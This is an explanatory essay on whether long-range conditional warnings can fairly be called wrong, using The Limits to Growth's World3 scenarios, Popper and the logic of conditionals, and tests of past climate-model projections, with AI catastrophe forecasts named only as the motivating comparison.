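# When a long-range conditional warning can fairly be called wrong: The Limits to Growth and forecasts of AI catastrophe

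## What The Limits to Growth said and when its scenarios turn down

*The Limits to Growth* is a 1972 book about what happens when population and industry keep growing on a planet of fixed size. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the general public and drew its conclusions from a computer model of the world. According to Dartmouth Library, it has sold more than 10 million copies in 28 languages. Readers have argued ever since over whether events have proved it right or wrong, although most of the dates that could settle the matter are recent or still to come. The book is therefore a good case for studying how to judge a conditional warning that reaches decades ahead. Many forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence are similar warnings.

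*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows et al., 1972) traces the project behind it to April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, prompted thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries to meet in Rome. The meeting led to the Club of Rome, an informal association whose members wanted policy-makers to treat the world's economic, political and environmental problems as one connected system. In the summer of 1970, Jay Forrester, an MIT professor and a pioneer of the modelling method known as system dynamics, presented a first global model at a conference on the project, and the Club commissioned a team at MIT to take the work further. Dennis Meadows directed the team of 17, and the Volkswagen Foundation funded it. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book.

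### The model

The team's model, World3, tracks population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who grow up to have children of their own. More factories make more machines, some of which are used to build further factories. As long as births exceed deaths and investment exceeds the wearing-out of capital, population and capital grow exponentially, by a percentage of their current size.

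The rest of World3 connects the two. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser, which helps feed the population. It also uses up resources and gives off pollution, which cuts harvests and shortens lives. As the best ores run out, mining the same amount of metal takes more capital, which leaves less for everything else.

Delays explain why growth in the model tends to end in a crash rather than a gentle levelling-off. Children take about 15 years to reach the age of parenthood, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after average fertility drops below replacement. Poisons also take time to move through the environment. In a separate simulation of the pesticide DDT, world use began to decline in 1970, but the amount in fish kept rising for another 11 years and did not fall back to its 1970 level until 1995. Meadows and colleagues compare growth with such delays to driving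 blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. Population and industry can pass the level that the planet can sustain well before the damage slows them down, which system modellers call overshoot.

World3 is deliberately coarse. It has one world population with no countries, one generalised resource that stands for every mineral and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants. It has no wars or epidemics. The team wanted to learn the system's behaviour mode, meaning the general shape of its path over time: steady growth, a smooth approach to a ceiling, oscillation, or overshoot followed by collapse. For the same reason, they left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the time axis vague.

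### Three conclusions

The introduction to the book has three numbered conclusions. In paraphrase:

1. If present growth trends in population, industrialization, pollution, food production and resource depletion "continue unchanged", the world will reach the limits to growth within the next one hundred years. The most probable result is "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.
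2. People can alter these trends and establish an ecological and economic stability that lasts far into the future, in which everyone's basic material needs are met.
3. If people choose that stability, the sooner they start working towards it, the better their chances.

The Limits to Growth warns of what would follow if present growth trends continued unchanged. It does not claim that they would continue, and its other two conclusions were written to persuade readers to make sure that they did not. The warning covers a hundred years, so if it is right and the trends continue, the outcome should occur by about 2072.

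Strictly, the hundred years apply only to reaching the limits. The decline comes afterwards, as the "most probable" result, and has no date. Later, The Limits to Growth says more firmly that, assuming no major change in the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within ...". A world that kept to its old habits and was still growing in the 2070s would contradict this claim, but one that changed its habits and stayed prosperous would not.

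### Four scenarios

A scenario, or run, is one pass of the model from 1900 to 2100 under one set of assumptions. Later writers count eleven, twelve or thirteen runs in the 1972 book. The book graphs twelve, so twelve is the natural count and eleven is too few. Thirteen is defensible if it includes a run with constant capital and a rising population, which the book mentions in half a sentence but does not plot. Four of the runs matter for the later debate.

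The standard run assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. Later papers call it business as usual, or BAU. It starts from what the authors considered a generous stock of resources, enough in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, but it still ends in collapse because the rate of use keeps climbing. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) explains the collapse by the rising share of the world's capital needed to extract resources. That share is only 5 per cent until about half of the original resources are gone, then climbs steeply, reaching one half by the time 30 per cent remain. Industry can then no longer replace its worn-out machinery. Its output falls, and farms, schools and hospitals lose supplies they have come to depend on. Population keeps rising for a while after industry has peaked, until hunger and poor medical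 care drive up the death rate.

The team then doubled the stock of resources, in case its first estimate was too low, and changed nothing else. The researcher Gaya Herrington calls this scenario BAU2 in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*. Industry grows larger than in the standard run and gives off pollution faster than the environment can absorb it. Harvests fail and the death rate jumps. Even the doubled resources are severely depleted by the end of the run, because a few more years of exponential growth are enough to use up the extra stock. Doubling the resources therefore postpones the collapse and changes its cause, but the shape of the curve stays the same.

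Meadows and colleagues tested whether technology could prevent the downturn by adding one measure at a time to the model, each starting in 1975. With abundant nuclear power and extensive recycling, pollution ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the model ran short of farmland and food. When they then doubled crop yields, industry grew so much that total pollution still rose to crisis level. The run that later papers call comprehensive technology combines all of these measures with perfect, voluntary birth control. For a time, population is constant and average income is close to that of the United States in the early 1970s. Then eroded land, depleted resources and accumulated pollution together end growth before 2100. Meadows and colleagues took this sequence as their best evidence that the problem was growth itself rather than any one shortage. Critics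 objected that technology enters the model in single steps while everything else keeps compounding, which challenges the assumptions more than the dates.

Only the stabilized world, where people stop growth before shortages do, avoids collapse. In one version, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990. Society also cuts resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, shifts spending from factory goods to education and health, puts food for everyone ahead of profit, protects its soil and builds machines to last longer. Industrial output per head settles at three times the 1970 world average. Total income per head is about $1,800 a year, half the American average of the time and about equal to the European one. A more realistic version, which replaces the strict equality of births and deaths with an average desired family of two children,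 is also stable, with more people and somewhat lower incomes. But when the same policies start in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages appear before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the model world uses about as many resources as it would have used in 125 years had the policies started in 1975.

Three of the authors revised the model and the book twice, as *Beyond the Limits* in 1992 and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* in 2004. The four scenarios kept their broad outlines, but the details changed. In the 2004 edition, according to *A Synopsis* by Meadows, Randers and Meadows, doubling resources lets industry grow 20 years longer than under business as usual. The 2004 run with all the technologies ends more mildly than the 1972 one. Population stays stable at just under eight billion, but industrial output begins to decline around 2040 because the capital needed for growth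 goes to protecting people from hunger, pollution, erosion and scarcity.

### When the standard run turns down

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) gives no dates for the turns in its standard run and calls the exact timing "not meaningful" in so coarse a model. The dates people cite come from later editions and from people who have read them off the model's output, and these readers disagree. Apart from Turner and the 2004 synopsis, two readings are useful to compare. One is in *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2020), a journal article that compares the scenarios with recent data. The other is in an article on the website Resilience.

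| Reading | What turns, and when |
|---|---|
| Turner | Industrial output per head falls sharply from about 2015; the death rate rises from about 2020; population falls from about 2030 |
| Meadows and colleagues, 2004 synopsis | Economic growth stops and reverses a few decades into the century; population peaks about 2030 |
| Herrington | Welfare indicators stop rising around 2020; a sharp decline starts around 2030 |
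| Resilience | Industrial output declines from the mid-2020s; population declines from the mid-2030s |
| A common summary | The global system collapses midway through the 21st century |

Part of the spread in dates comes from differences between versions of the model. Herrington notes in the Club of Rome article that the team updated World3 for each book, so the scenarios differ "slightly to moderately" between books. Earlier comparisons with data, including Turner's, used the 1972 version, while Herrington used the 2004 version. Recalibrating the model also shifts the curves. When Nebel and colleagues refitted it to recent data in 2023, most of the peaks came out higher and a few years later. Turner's dates and those on Resilience differ by about the same number of years.

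The rest of the spread comes from people dating different points on the same curve. Turner's 2015 marks the onset, when industrial output per head starts to fall. "Midway through the century" describes a collapse that is well under way. In Turner's account, population falls by about half a billion per decade from about 2030, so by 2050 the model world has lost roughly a billion people, and a reader looking for the collapse as a whole will naturally place it there. Readers can start checking the onset in the 2010s, but they must wait until the 2050s to check the collapse as a whole.

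The onset of the downturn is the better test, because The Limits to Growth claims validity for each graph only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. According to the book, people would surely change their behaviour once incomes began to fall, and World3 has no equations for that. The standard run's results for 2050 or 2080 therefore illustrate what could follow, and a mismatch there would count for little against the book.

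When decline begins depends on the scenario. BAU2 turns down roughly two decades after the standard run, and the 2004 comprehensive-technology run turns down in about 2040. The stabilized-world scenario does not collapse. Someone who believes that the world has more resources or better technology than the standard run assumes should expect growth to continue through the 2020s, even if the book's main claims are right.

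Turner, who defends the book and relies on Ugo Bardi's history of its reception, recounts that three economists attacked it in the *New York Times* within weeks of publication and wrongly said that all its simulations ended in collapse. In 1989 *Forbes* ran an article against it titled "Dr. Doom". Through the 1990s critics repeated that it had forecast global collapse before 2000. None of its scenarios shows this, although critics could cite a separate table of mineral reserves in its second chapter. By then many educated people assumed that events had refuted the book.

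Opinion began to shift in 2000, when the energy analyst Matthew Simmons suggested that the modelling had been more accurate than people thought. In 2008 Turner reported that thirty years of data compared very well with the standard run, and others soon spoke of vindication. Population and industrial output in the standard run were still rising both when the book was called refuted in the 1990s and when it was called vindicated in 2008. Population in that run does not peak until about 2030.

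## Projection, prediction and conditional forecast

People who called *The Limits to Growth* refuted and people who called it vindicated both compared its standard run with events, as one might check a weather forecast against the weather. Whether that is fair depends on what the curve was meant to show, because the same curve can be presented as a projection, a prediction or a conditional forecast.

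Suppose a modeller draws a curve of world population that peaks in 2030 and then falls. She may mean only that her equations and starting values produce this curve. That claim is a pure projection, and it is false only if the curve does not follow from those assumptions, for instance because she made a programming error. It can be checked before 2030, and what happens that year cannot refute it.

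She may instead mean that the world's population will peak around 2030 if people go on living as they have. That is a conditional forecast about the world rather than the calculation, and it is false if people do go on as before and the peak does not come. Or she may mean, without any condition, that population will peak around 2030. That is a prediction, and it is false if the peak does not come, whatever people did in the meantime.

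Pure projections and conditional forecasts are both conditional projections, since neither includes a claim that the assumptions will hold. Events can show a conditional forecast to be wrong, but not a pure projection.

| | Condition holds, outcome occurs | Condition holds, outcome fails | Condition fails, outcome occurs | Condition fails, outcome fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure projection | no bearing | no bearing | no bearing | no bearing |
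| Conditional forecast | supported | false | untested | untested |
| Prediction | true | false | true | false |

Most disagreements are about the last column. If people start having far fewer children and population then departs from the graph, a critic who read the graph as a prediction will count a miss, but a defender who read it as a conditional forecast will count neither a hit nor a miss.

When a forecast's condition is never met, it is more sensible to call the forecast untested, and give it neither credit nor blame, than to call it true. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, but under that rule a forecaster could earn a perfect record by attaching an impossible condition to every forecast. What would have happened if the condition had held is still a good question, but it cannot be settled directly from the historical record.

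If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, her forecast was not false, although a long run of such days would discredit her. A warning about the twenty-first century can't be tested over a long run, because the century happens only once. An outcome that goes against a "most probable result" therefore lowers confidence in the forecast without refuting it. A claim about the future also needs a time horizon. Without one, a claim such as "growth will end one day" can't be shown to be false, because growth could still end later.

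### What the authors claimed

Before presenting their results, Meadows and colleagues wrote that finding the world's behaviour modes is prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word", and that their graphs do not give exact values for any particular year. To predict the earth's population in 1993 within a few per cent, they would have needed a much more complicated model and better information than anyone had. They also declined to forecast the population of the United States, the national product of Brazil or the world's food production for 2015.

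Meadows and colleagues compared the knowledge they wanted about the world economy to what anyone knows about a ball thrown straight up. It will slow down, turn and fall faster and faster until it hits the ground. It will not go into orbit or loop three times before landing. But predicting how high it will go, or where and when it will land, requires a detailed calculation from the wind, the altitude and the force of the throw.

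This passage is a refusal to predict precisely, though readers often take it as a refusal to predict at all. "The ball will come down" is a prediction, and a ball that sailed off into space would refute it. The behaviour modes in the book are predictions that can be refuted in the same way. Expecting the world to overshoot and collapse, as deer populations do when they overgraze their range, rules out a smooth levelling-off.

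*The Limits to Growth* argues that the mode can be known without the dates because the structure of the feedback loops matters far more than the numbers in them. For example, the researchers had little evidence on how much global pollution shortens lives, so they tried several curves in the model. The overall mode hardly changed, and they settled on a cautious guess in which ten times the pollution has almost no effect on lifespan and a hundred times has a great effect. They argued that different numbers could change the time of a collapse but not the mode itself.

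The comparison with a ball is inexact in one respect, because a ball cannot decide to stop rising. Meadows and colleagues concluded that the world was bound to grow and collapse only on the assumption that "our present way of doing things will not change". They thought there was ample evidence of human ingenuity and social flexibility. Unlike the claim about the ball, their claim about the mode is therefore conditional on how people act.

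The warning in The Limits to Growth is still a claim about the world. The book says "with some confidence" that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop" within a century. It bases this confidence on the model's use of the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case and its omission of wars and epidemics, which make growth last longer in the model than "it probably can continue in the real world". That comparison goes beyond reporting the output of a set of equations. The book also presents its broad conclusions as likely to survive later revisions of the model. The standard run alone is a pure projection, but the argument built on it is a conditional forecast, which can be wrong.

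### Demographers and climate scientists

Demographers distinguish projections from forecasts. Their field's dictionary, which the US National Academies quote, defines population projections as calculations of how a population will develop under certain assumptions, usually about future fertility, mortality and migration. It adds that they are "in general purely formal calculations". It defines a forecast as a projection whose assumptions are thought to give a realistic picture of the probable future.

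Under these definitions, a projection and a forecast can contain the same numbers. The difference is what someone, not necessarily the demographer, believes about the assumptions. A planner who relies on an official projection to decide how many schools to build is treating it as a forecast. According to the National Academies, some demographers avoid the word "forecast" because they fear it suggests too much confidence in the results.

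Calling a figure a projection has not stopped people from checking it against the outcome. Robert Wyman's *The Projection Problem* (2003) collects cases in which projections went badly wrong. In one, world population grew three and a half times as fast as projected, although Wyman grants that the two men whose figures he discusses had clearly stated how hypothetical their numbers were. In another, the US Census Bureau published a range of future American populations in 1947, and within three years the actual population was above the top of the range. The bureau raised its figures, but the population in 1975 was below the lowest figure it had published four years earlier.

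It may be unfair to count a miss as an error when the projection is a single line labelled "if fertility stays at this level". But when an office publishes a high line and a low line as the span of reasonable assumptions, readers rightly expect the actual figure to fall between them. The bureau's arithmetic may have been faultless in 1947, but it misjudged which assumptions were reasonable.

Climate scientists have tried to distinguish the two terms by convention. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes projections rather than predictions, and so do most modelling centres, according to CSAG, a climate research group at the University of Cape Town. The group thinks this is right for periods of several decades, because scientists can describe only some of the possible risks. It adds that scientists sometimes confuse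 the two words, including at the UK Met Office.

The guidelines use "prediction" for probable developments and "projection" for possible ones. When Bray and von Storch (2009) surveyed climate scientists for *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, about 29 per cent associated probable developments with projections, and about 20 per cent associated possible developments with predictions. If specialists disagree like this, a reader cannot tell from the word alone what an author is claiming.

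The guidelines also conflate how likely the condition is with how likely the outcome is if the condition holds. A collapse could be nearly certain if the world never changes its habits, yet improbable overall because the world will probably change them. When an author calls the collapse "possible", readers can't tell whether the author doubts the condition or doubts that it would lead to collapse.

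### Popper on prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished conditional from unconditional statements to attack historicism, the doctrine that social science can foretell the course of history much as astronomers foretell eclipses. He had Marxism chiefly in mind, and the forecasting he attacked was bolder than anything in *The Limits to Growth*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that ordinary scientific predictions have the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place". His example from economics was that shortages and price controls, without effective punishment, will produce a black market. Scientists can arrive at a prophecy, which has the form "Y will take place", only by adding to a conditional prediction the statement that its condition is fulfilled.

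Astronomers can predict eclipses far in the future because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Modern society is none of these things, and Popper concluded that science could not yield long-term prophecies about it.

By Popper's analysis, the book's warning becomes a prediction of collapse only if someone adds the premise that present growth trends will continue for decades, whatever billions of people learn or decide in the meantime. His argument therefore counts against readers who treated *The Limits to Growth* as a prophecy, including those who did so to mock it. It largely does not apply to Meadows and colleagues, because they made the continuation of those trends a condition of their warning.

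Conditional forecasts do not entirely escape Popper's criticism. He distinguished laws from trends and held that even a conditional prediction cannot rest on a trend, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Some of the links in World3 look like trends. For example, the model makes the number of children people want depend on industrial output per head, because birth rates have fallen wherever economies have developed. Meadows and colleagues conceded that new policies or social changes might alter this relationship. Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, which is a problem for any assumption about technology that has to hold for a hundred years.

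The natural defence is that "no major change in the present system" covers these links too. That works, but it makes the condition much wider than it first appears. Growth must continue, families must respond to income as they did before, and so must mines, farms and factories to investment. A condition that requires more is met less often, so the forecast has fewer chances to fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one critic, Hudelson, who contends that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. If there are such laws, World3 might contain some of them, but one would have to argue for that separately for each causal link in the model.

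### "It was only a projection"

Critics suspect that these distinctions are meant to keep The Limits to Growth from ever being wrong, since its authors could claim to have foreseen a collapse if one came and deny having predicted it if none did. The suspicion has some merit. A defence of the book on the website of the French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici says that the report foresaw nothing in a precise way. That is true, but the same defence could be used to dismiss any evidence against the book.

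In *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast* (2014), the statistician William Briggs argued that a bad climate forecast comes from a flawed model, and that calling the forecast a projection afterwards doesn't change this. A critic of Briggs had already insisted on the climate blog HotWhopper (2014) that projections, scenarios and forecasts are different things.

Both are partly right. If the condition held and the projected outcome did not occur, calling the claim a "projection" should not excuse the error, and Briggs's complaint is fair. But he asks for something impossible when the condition was not met. Suppose a modeller calculates the warming that would follow from a doubling of emissions, and emissions then fall by half. Temperature measurements cannot verify or refute her figure. The most anyone can do is rerun her model with the actual emissions and compare the result with the measured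 temperatures.

The complaint has two stronger forms when applied to *The Limits to Growth*. The first is that a behaviour mode is itself a path over time. "Overshoot and collapse" means that population and industry will rise, peak and then fall, which seems to differ from a forecast only in being vaguer. The second is that a warning makes no sense unless its author thinks the condition likely. A notice that a bridge will give way under a forty-tonne lorry is no reason to close the bridge if no such lorry ever comes that way. Meadows and colleagues plainly thought their condition likely. They wrote that most policy-makers seemed to be pursuing goals at odds with the book's conclusions, and they published an unfinished model because decisions could not wait for a perfect one.

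The first point is correct, but it shows that the warning can be refuted. *The Limits to Growth* ruled out a future that many of its critics expected, in which old habits continue and growth never ends. Population and industry do not both grow all the way to 2100 in any of the book's runs.

The second point is more damaging. *The Limits to Growth* also claimed that its condition would probably hold, meaning that the world would go on as before unless people deliberately changed course. This is weaker than predicting a collapse, and a warning that people heed should not count as a mistake. But suppose the condition fails for reasons unrelated to the warning, for example because parents in growing cities want fewer children anyway. Then the book overestimated the danger, even if it was right about what would have followed without the change. "It was only a projection" may be a good defence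 of the model in that case, but it is a poor defence of the alarm, so the two should be judged separately.

A vague condition can still make a forecast impossible to refute. Some "major change in the present system" will occur in any period of fifty years, so a defender can always point to one afterwards and say that the condition failed. Popper met a similar problem with scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to accept that scientists may adjust a theory's supporting assumptions when a prediction fails, and objected only to adjustments made solely to avoid refutation. Similarly, anyone who says that the condition failed should be able to state what would have counted as meeting it, and should apply the same standard if a collapse occurs.

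### Five sentences from the book

*The Limits to Growth* makes several kinds of statements, sometimes on the same page, so a single verdict on the whole book will be wrong about some of them. Five sentences from Meadows and colleagues show the range.

According to the caption to the standard run, population growth "is finally halted by a rise in the death rate" because food and medical services have declined. The present tense indicates that the caption describes a computer run, which makes it a pure projection. Anyone with the model's equations can check it by running them with the same inputs. The caption would be false if population in that run stopped growing for some other reason, but not if a real population stopped growing because people had fewer children.

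The second sentence concerns population over the following 60 years. If death rates keep falling and efforts to lower fertility succeed no better than in the past, "there will be four people in the world for every one person living today". This is a conditional forecast based on a projection that is easy to check. At the 1970 growth rate of 2.1 per cent a year, a population multiplies by about 3.5 in 60 years. Quadrupling requires average growth of 2.3 per cent, which is plausible if death rates fall and birth rates barely change, so the projection is sound. It takes the population from 3.6 billion in 1970 to more than 14 billion around 2030. The actual population is far below that, but birth rates have fallen much further than the forecast's condition allows, so the forecast is untested.

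A page earlier, The Limits to Growth had said that there was "no possibility of leveling off the population growth curve before the year 2000", even on the most optimistic assumption about fertility. This was a well-made prediction, because most of the parents of 2000 were already alive and population would keep growing at any believable birth rate unless deaths rose sharply. Population was still growing in 2000. The book's figure of around 7 billion people in 30 years was riskier because it depended on how quickly fertility fell, and it proved too high by more than half a billion.

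The book's second conclusion, that "it is possible to alter these growth trends" and reach a lasting stability, fits none of the three definitions because it is a claim about what people could do. One lasting success would prove it true, but failure would prove very little, since people might fail at something possible because they didn't try hard enough or didn't try at all. The stabilized runs show only that such a path exists in World3.

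The first conclusion is the one people usually mean when they say the book was right or wrong. It is a conditional forecast in two steps, that growth will reach its limits and that a decline will follow. If growth continued unchanged past 2072, the first step would be false. If growth reached the limits and then tapered off gently, that would count against the second step without quite refuting it, because The Limits to Growth calls the decline only probable. Testing either step requires first deciding what it would mean for the five trends to continue unchanged.

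## Whether the condition has been met

If the trends described in *The Limits to Growth* have changed since 1972, the lack of a collapse cannot refute its warning, nor would a collapse confirm it. This follows from what people commit themselves to when they say "if", but philosophers disagree about what that is, and their three main accounts give different results when a condition is not met.

### A bet that is off

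Suppose Anna bets that if it rains on Saturday, the home team will lose. If it rains, she wins the bet if the team loses and forfeits her stake if it doesn't. If Saturday is dry, the bet is off and she gets her stake back, whatever the score. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1935 that conditional statements work the same way. As Égré, Rossi and Sprenger explain in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2019), he gave such statements three possible values: true, false and, whenever the condition fails, null.

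*On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) explains how to price such a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if growth continues unchanged and a decline follows, and nothing if growth continues unchanged without a decline. If growth does not continue unchanged, the seller refunds the price. Someone who thinks a decline is 70 per cent likely, given unchanged growth, should be willing to pay $70. The price doesn't depend on how likely growth is to continue unchanged, so someone who is almost sure that it won't can pay as much as someone who is sure that it will.

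If a forecast's condition was not met, the outcome does not show whether the forecast was excellent or foolish. Similarly, a buyer who gets a refund on a $70 ticket cannot tell from the outcome whether $70 was a sensible price, since the ticket may have been worth $95 or $5.

The second account is the rule of elementary logic that an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) shows how badly this rule fits ordinary reasoning. A voter might think that the Republicans will lose an election, and not believe that they would double income tax if they won. Most people would find her views sensible. Under the rule, however, she contradicts herself, because expecting the Republicans to lose commits her to thinking that "if they win, they will double income tax" is probably true. In the same way, anyone who expected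 the world to change its habits would have to think that the warning in *The Limits to Growth* is probably true, and that the opposite claim, that unchanged growth leads to lasting prosperity, is probably true as well.

People do not seem to reason like this. Égré and colleagues cite an experiment by Baratgin and others in which participants judged conditional sentences "true", "false" or "neither". De Finetti's scheme fitted the answers better than the competing schemes did.

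On the third account, whether a warning was right depends on what would have happened if its condition had been met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling someone, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock." The person leaves the wire alone, so a bet on the shock is off. But the warning still seems right if the wire was live and wrong if it was dead. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed imagining that the person does touch the wire and everything else stays as close as possible to the way it was. The warning is true if the person would then get a shock.

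An electrician can test a warning about a live wire with a meter, but testing a warning about the world economy requires a model of a history that did not happen. The modeller must first decide what else would have been different in that history. For instance, if families had gone on having as many children as in 1970, the reason might have been that they had stayed poorer, in which case industry would have grown more slowly too. Such a counterfactual claim can be true or false, but people can be no more confident in it than they are in the model.

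### Fourteen billion people

The simplest case is the book's forecast that there would be four people in 2030 for every one alive in 1970, or 14.4 billion in all, if death rates kept falling and efforts to lower fertility succeeded no better than before. The first condition has broadly been met, but the second has not. Average life expectancy, which Meadows and colleagues put at about 53 years, has risen a long way since. Fertility had fallen only slightly from its historical level by 1970. According to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2.

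World population in July 2026 was 8.30 billion according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces United Nations figures, and 8.2 billion according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). At the current pace it will reach about 8.6 billion in 2030, nearly six billion short of the book's figure. It may never reach that figure, since the United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

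The condition attached to the figure of 14.4 billion was not met, so a bet on it would be called off and both sides would get their stakes back. For the same reason, a critic cannot fairly count the missing six billion among the book's errors.

The counterfactual is unusually easy to judge here, because population changes only through births and deaths and the condition fixes the course of both. Since 1970 population has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year on average, against the 2.3 per cent needed to quadruple it. If births had stayed high while deaths kept falling, there would almost certainly have been about 14 billion people by 2030. But we can learn little from this about limits to growth, because the condition itself rules out the famines and epidemics that might have kept population below that figure. The main warning is harder to judge because it doesn't fix the future death rate,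 which has to be worked out along with food, industry and pollution.

### Three readings of "unchanged"

The main warning applies if present growth trends "continue unchanged". That could mean that the growth rates stay the same, that policies stay the same, or that the relationships between population, industry and the other variables stay the same.

On the first reading, the condition failed long ago. Population was growing by 2.1 per cent a year in 1970. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which also draws on United Nations data, puts the rate at roughly 1.2 per cent at the start of the 2000s and 0.8 per cent in the year to October 2025. The book estimates doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate, which gives 33 years for 1970 and more than 80 now. Industrial output grew by 7 per cent a year between 1963 and 1968. At that rate, it would now be about fifty times its 1968 level, and it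 is not close to that. In any case, the condition names five trends, so a clear change in one of them is enough for it to fail.

This reading is still open to argument, because the result depends on the unit. The world gained about 76 million people in 1970 and, according to DataReportal, 69 million in the year to October 2025, so growth has hardly slowed when counted in people. But Meadows and colleagues clearly meant percentages. They contrasted exponential growth with the savings of a miser who puts $10 under his mattress every year. They also noted that the percentage had been rising, from about 0.3 in 1650, so someone in 1970 could have taken "the present trend" to mean a growth rate that keeps rising.

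The first reading can't be what *The Limits to Growth* meant, however. Population in its standard run stops growing in about 2030, so the growth rate must fall to zero by then. If a falling growth rate broke the condition, the standard run would break it too, even though that run is meant to show what happens when nothing important changes.

The second reading is closer to the description of the standard run, which assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world economy works. Governments have changed many policies since 1972, and some of those changes have cut pollution or helped people have fewer children. But the world has not adopted anything like the book's stabilized scenario, in which investment only replaces worn-out machines, and most governments still want their economies to grow. People can dispute whether this amounts to a "major change in the present system",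 because the book gives no threshold.

The third reading is more exact. In World3, people have fewer children as industrial output per head rises. If births have fallen because people have become richer, the relationship in the model has held, and the fall in the growth rate is part of business as usual. If births have fallen for some other reason, the relationship has changed.

Recent figures suggest that both have happened. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found long-term declines in fertility in 219 of 236 countries and territories. In 2025 women in Thailand were having 0.87 children on average, in Colombia 1.01 and in Mexico 1.51. None of these countries is among the richest, and the economists think the figures challenge the old assumption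 that very low fertility is confined to wealthy countries. They considered explanations including housing costs, government policy, changing social norms and smartphones, and found none sufficient by itself.

| Reading of "unchanged" | What has happened | Has the condition held? |
|---|---|---|
| Same growth rates | Population growth has fallen from 2.1 to about 0.8 per cent a year | No |
| Same policies and values | Many particular reforms, but no general decision to stop growing | Largely, though people can dispute it |
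| Same relationships as in World3 | Births have fallen as incomes rose, but recently also in countries that are not rich | In part; each relationship needs its own check |

The third reading fits the book best. It makes the standard run consistent with its own description, and readers can check it without first deciding what counts as a major change. Under this reading, the forecast of 14.4 billion people no longer applies, because its condition mentions fertility directly and fertility fell. The main warning may still apply, because World3 already allows for some fall in fertility.

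Each reading has a drawback for a defender of the book. Under the first, she can explain away the absence of a collapse, but she can't credit the book for the years in which the standard run matched the data, because its condition had already failed by then. Under the third, she can keep that credit, but the forecast can still turn out to be false.

### Running the old model on what really happened

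Climate scientists can test a forecast even when its conditions were not met. Their models separate assumptions about physics, such as how strongly the atmosphere responds to extra carbon dioxide, from assumptions about how much people will emit, so researchers can rerun an old model with the actual emissions, or rescale its results, to see whether the physics was right.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. It followed each one from its publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. The first test compared the projected warming with the measured warming, and counted a projection as consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed.

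Their second test corrects for wrong assumptions about emissions by dividing the warming by the increase in forcing. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projects 0.9 degrees of warming from an extra 1.5 watts, and the world warms by 0.6 degrees from an extra 1 watt. The projected warming is 50% too high, but the ratio is 0.6 degrees per watt in both cases, so the model had the physics right. Hausfather and colleagues then multiplied each ratio by 3.7 watts, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to express it as warming per doubling. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

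The best-known of them come from James Hansen of NASA, whose 1988 model featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. Hansen published three scenarios. In Scenario A emissions grew fast, and in Scenario C people cut them drastically. He called Scenario B, which fell between the two, "perhaps the most plausible of the three". It projected about 54 per cent more warming than occurred, and critics have cited it as a failure ever since. Much of the excess came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

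Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 means a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no warming.

| Hansen's scenario | Growth in forcing, compared with the best estimate of what happened | Score for warming alone | Score after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 per cent faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27 per cent faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
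| C | Roughly no growth after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The correction makes Scenarios A and B pass and Scenario C fail, although all three came from the same model. Dividing warming by forcing works when forcing rises steadily, but in Scenario C forcing levels off. The planet keeps warming for a while because the oceans take time to catch up, so the ratio comes out too high. Rescaling fails when the real inputs are very unlike the assumed ones. Running the model again avoids this particular problem.

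The correction lowered some forecasters' scores. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-highest score on warming alone, 0.91, but after the correction it scored 0.41 and failed the test. Like several others of the period, it left out the time the oceans take to warm, so its temperatures rose too readily. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. The two mistakes largely cancelled out. The average score across all the projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

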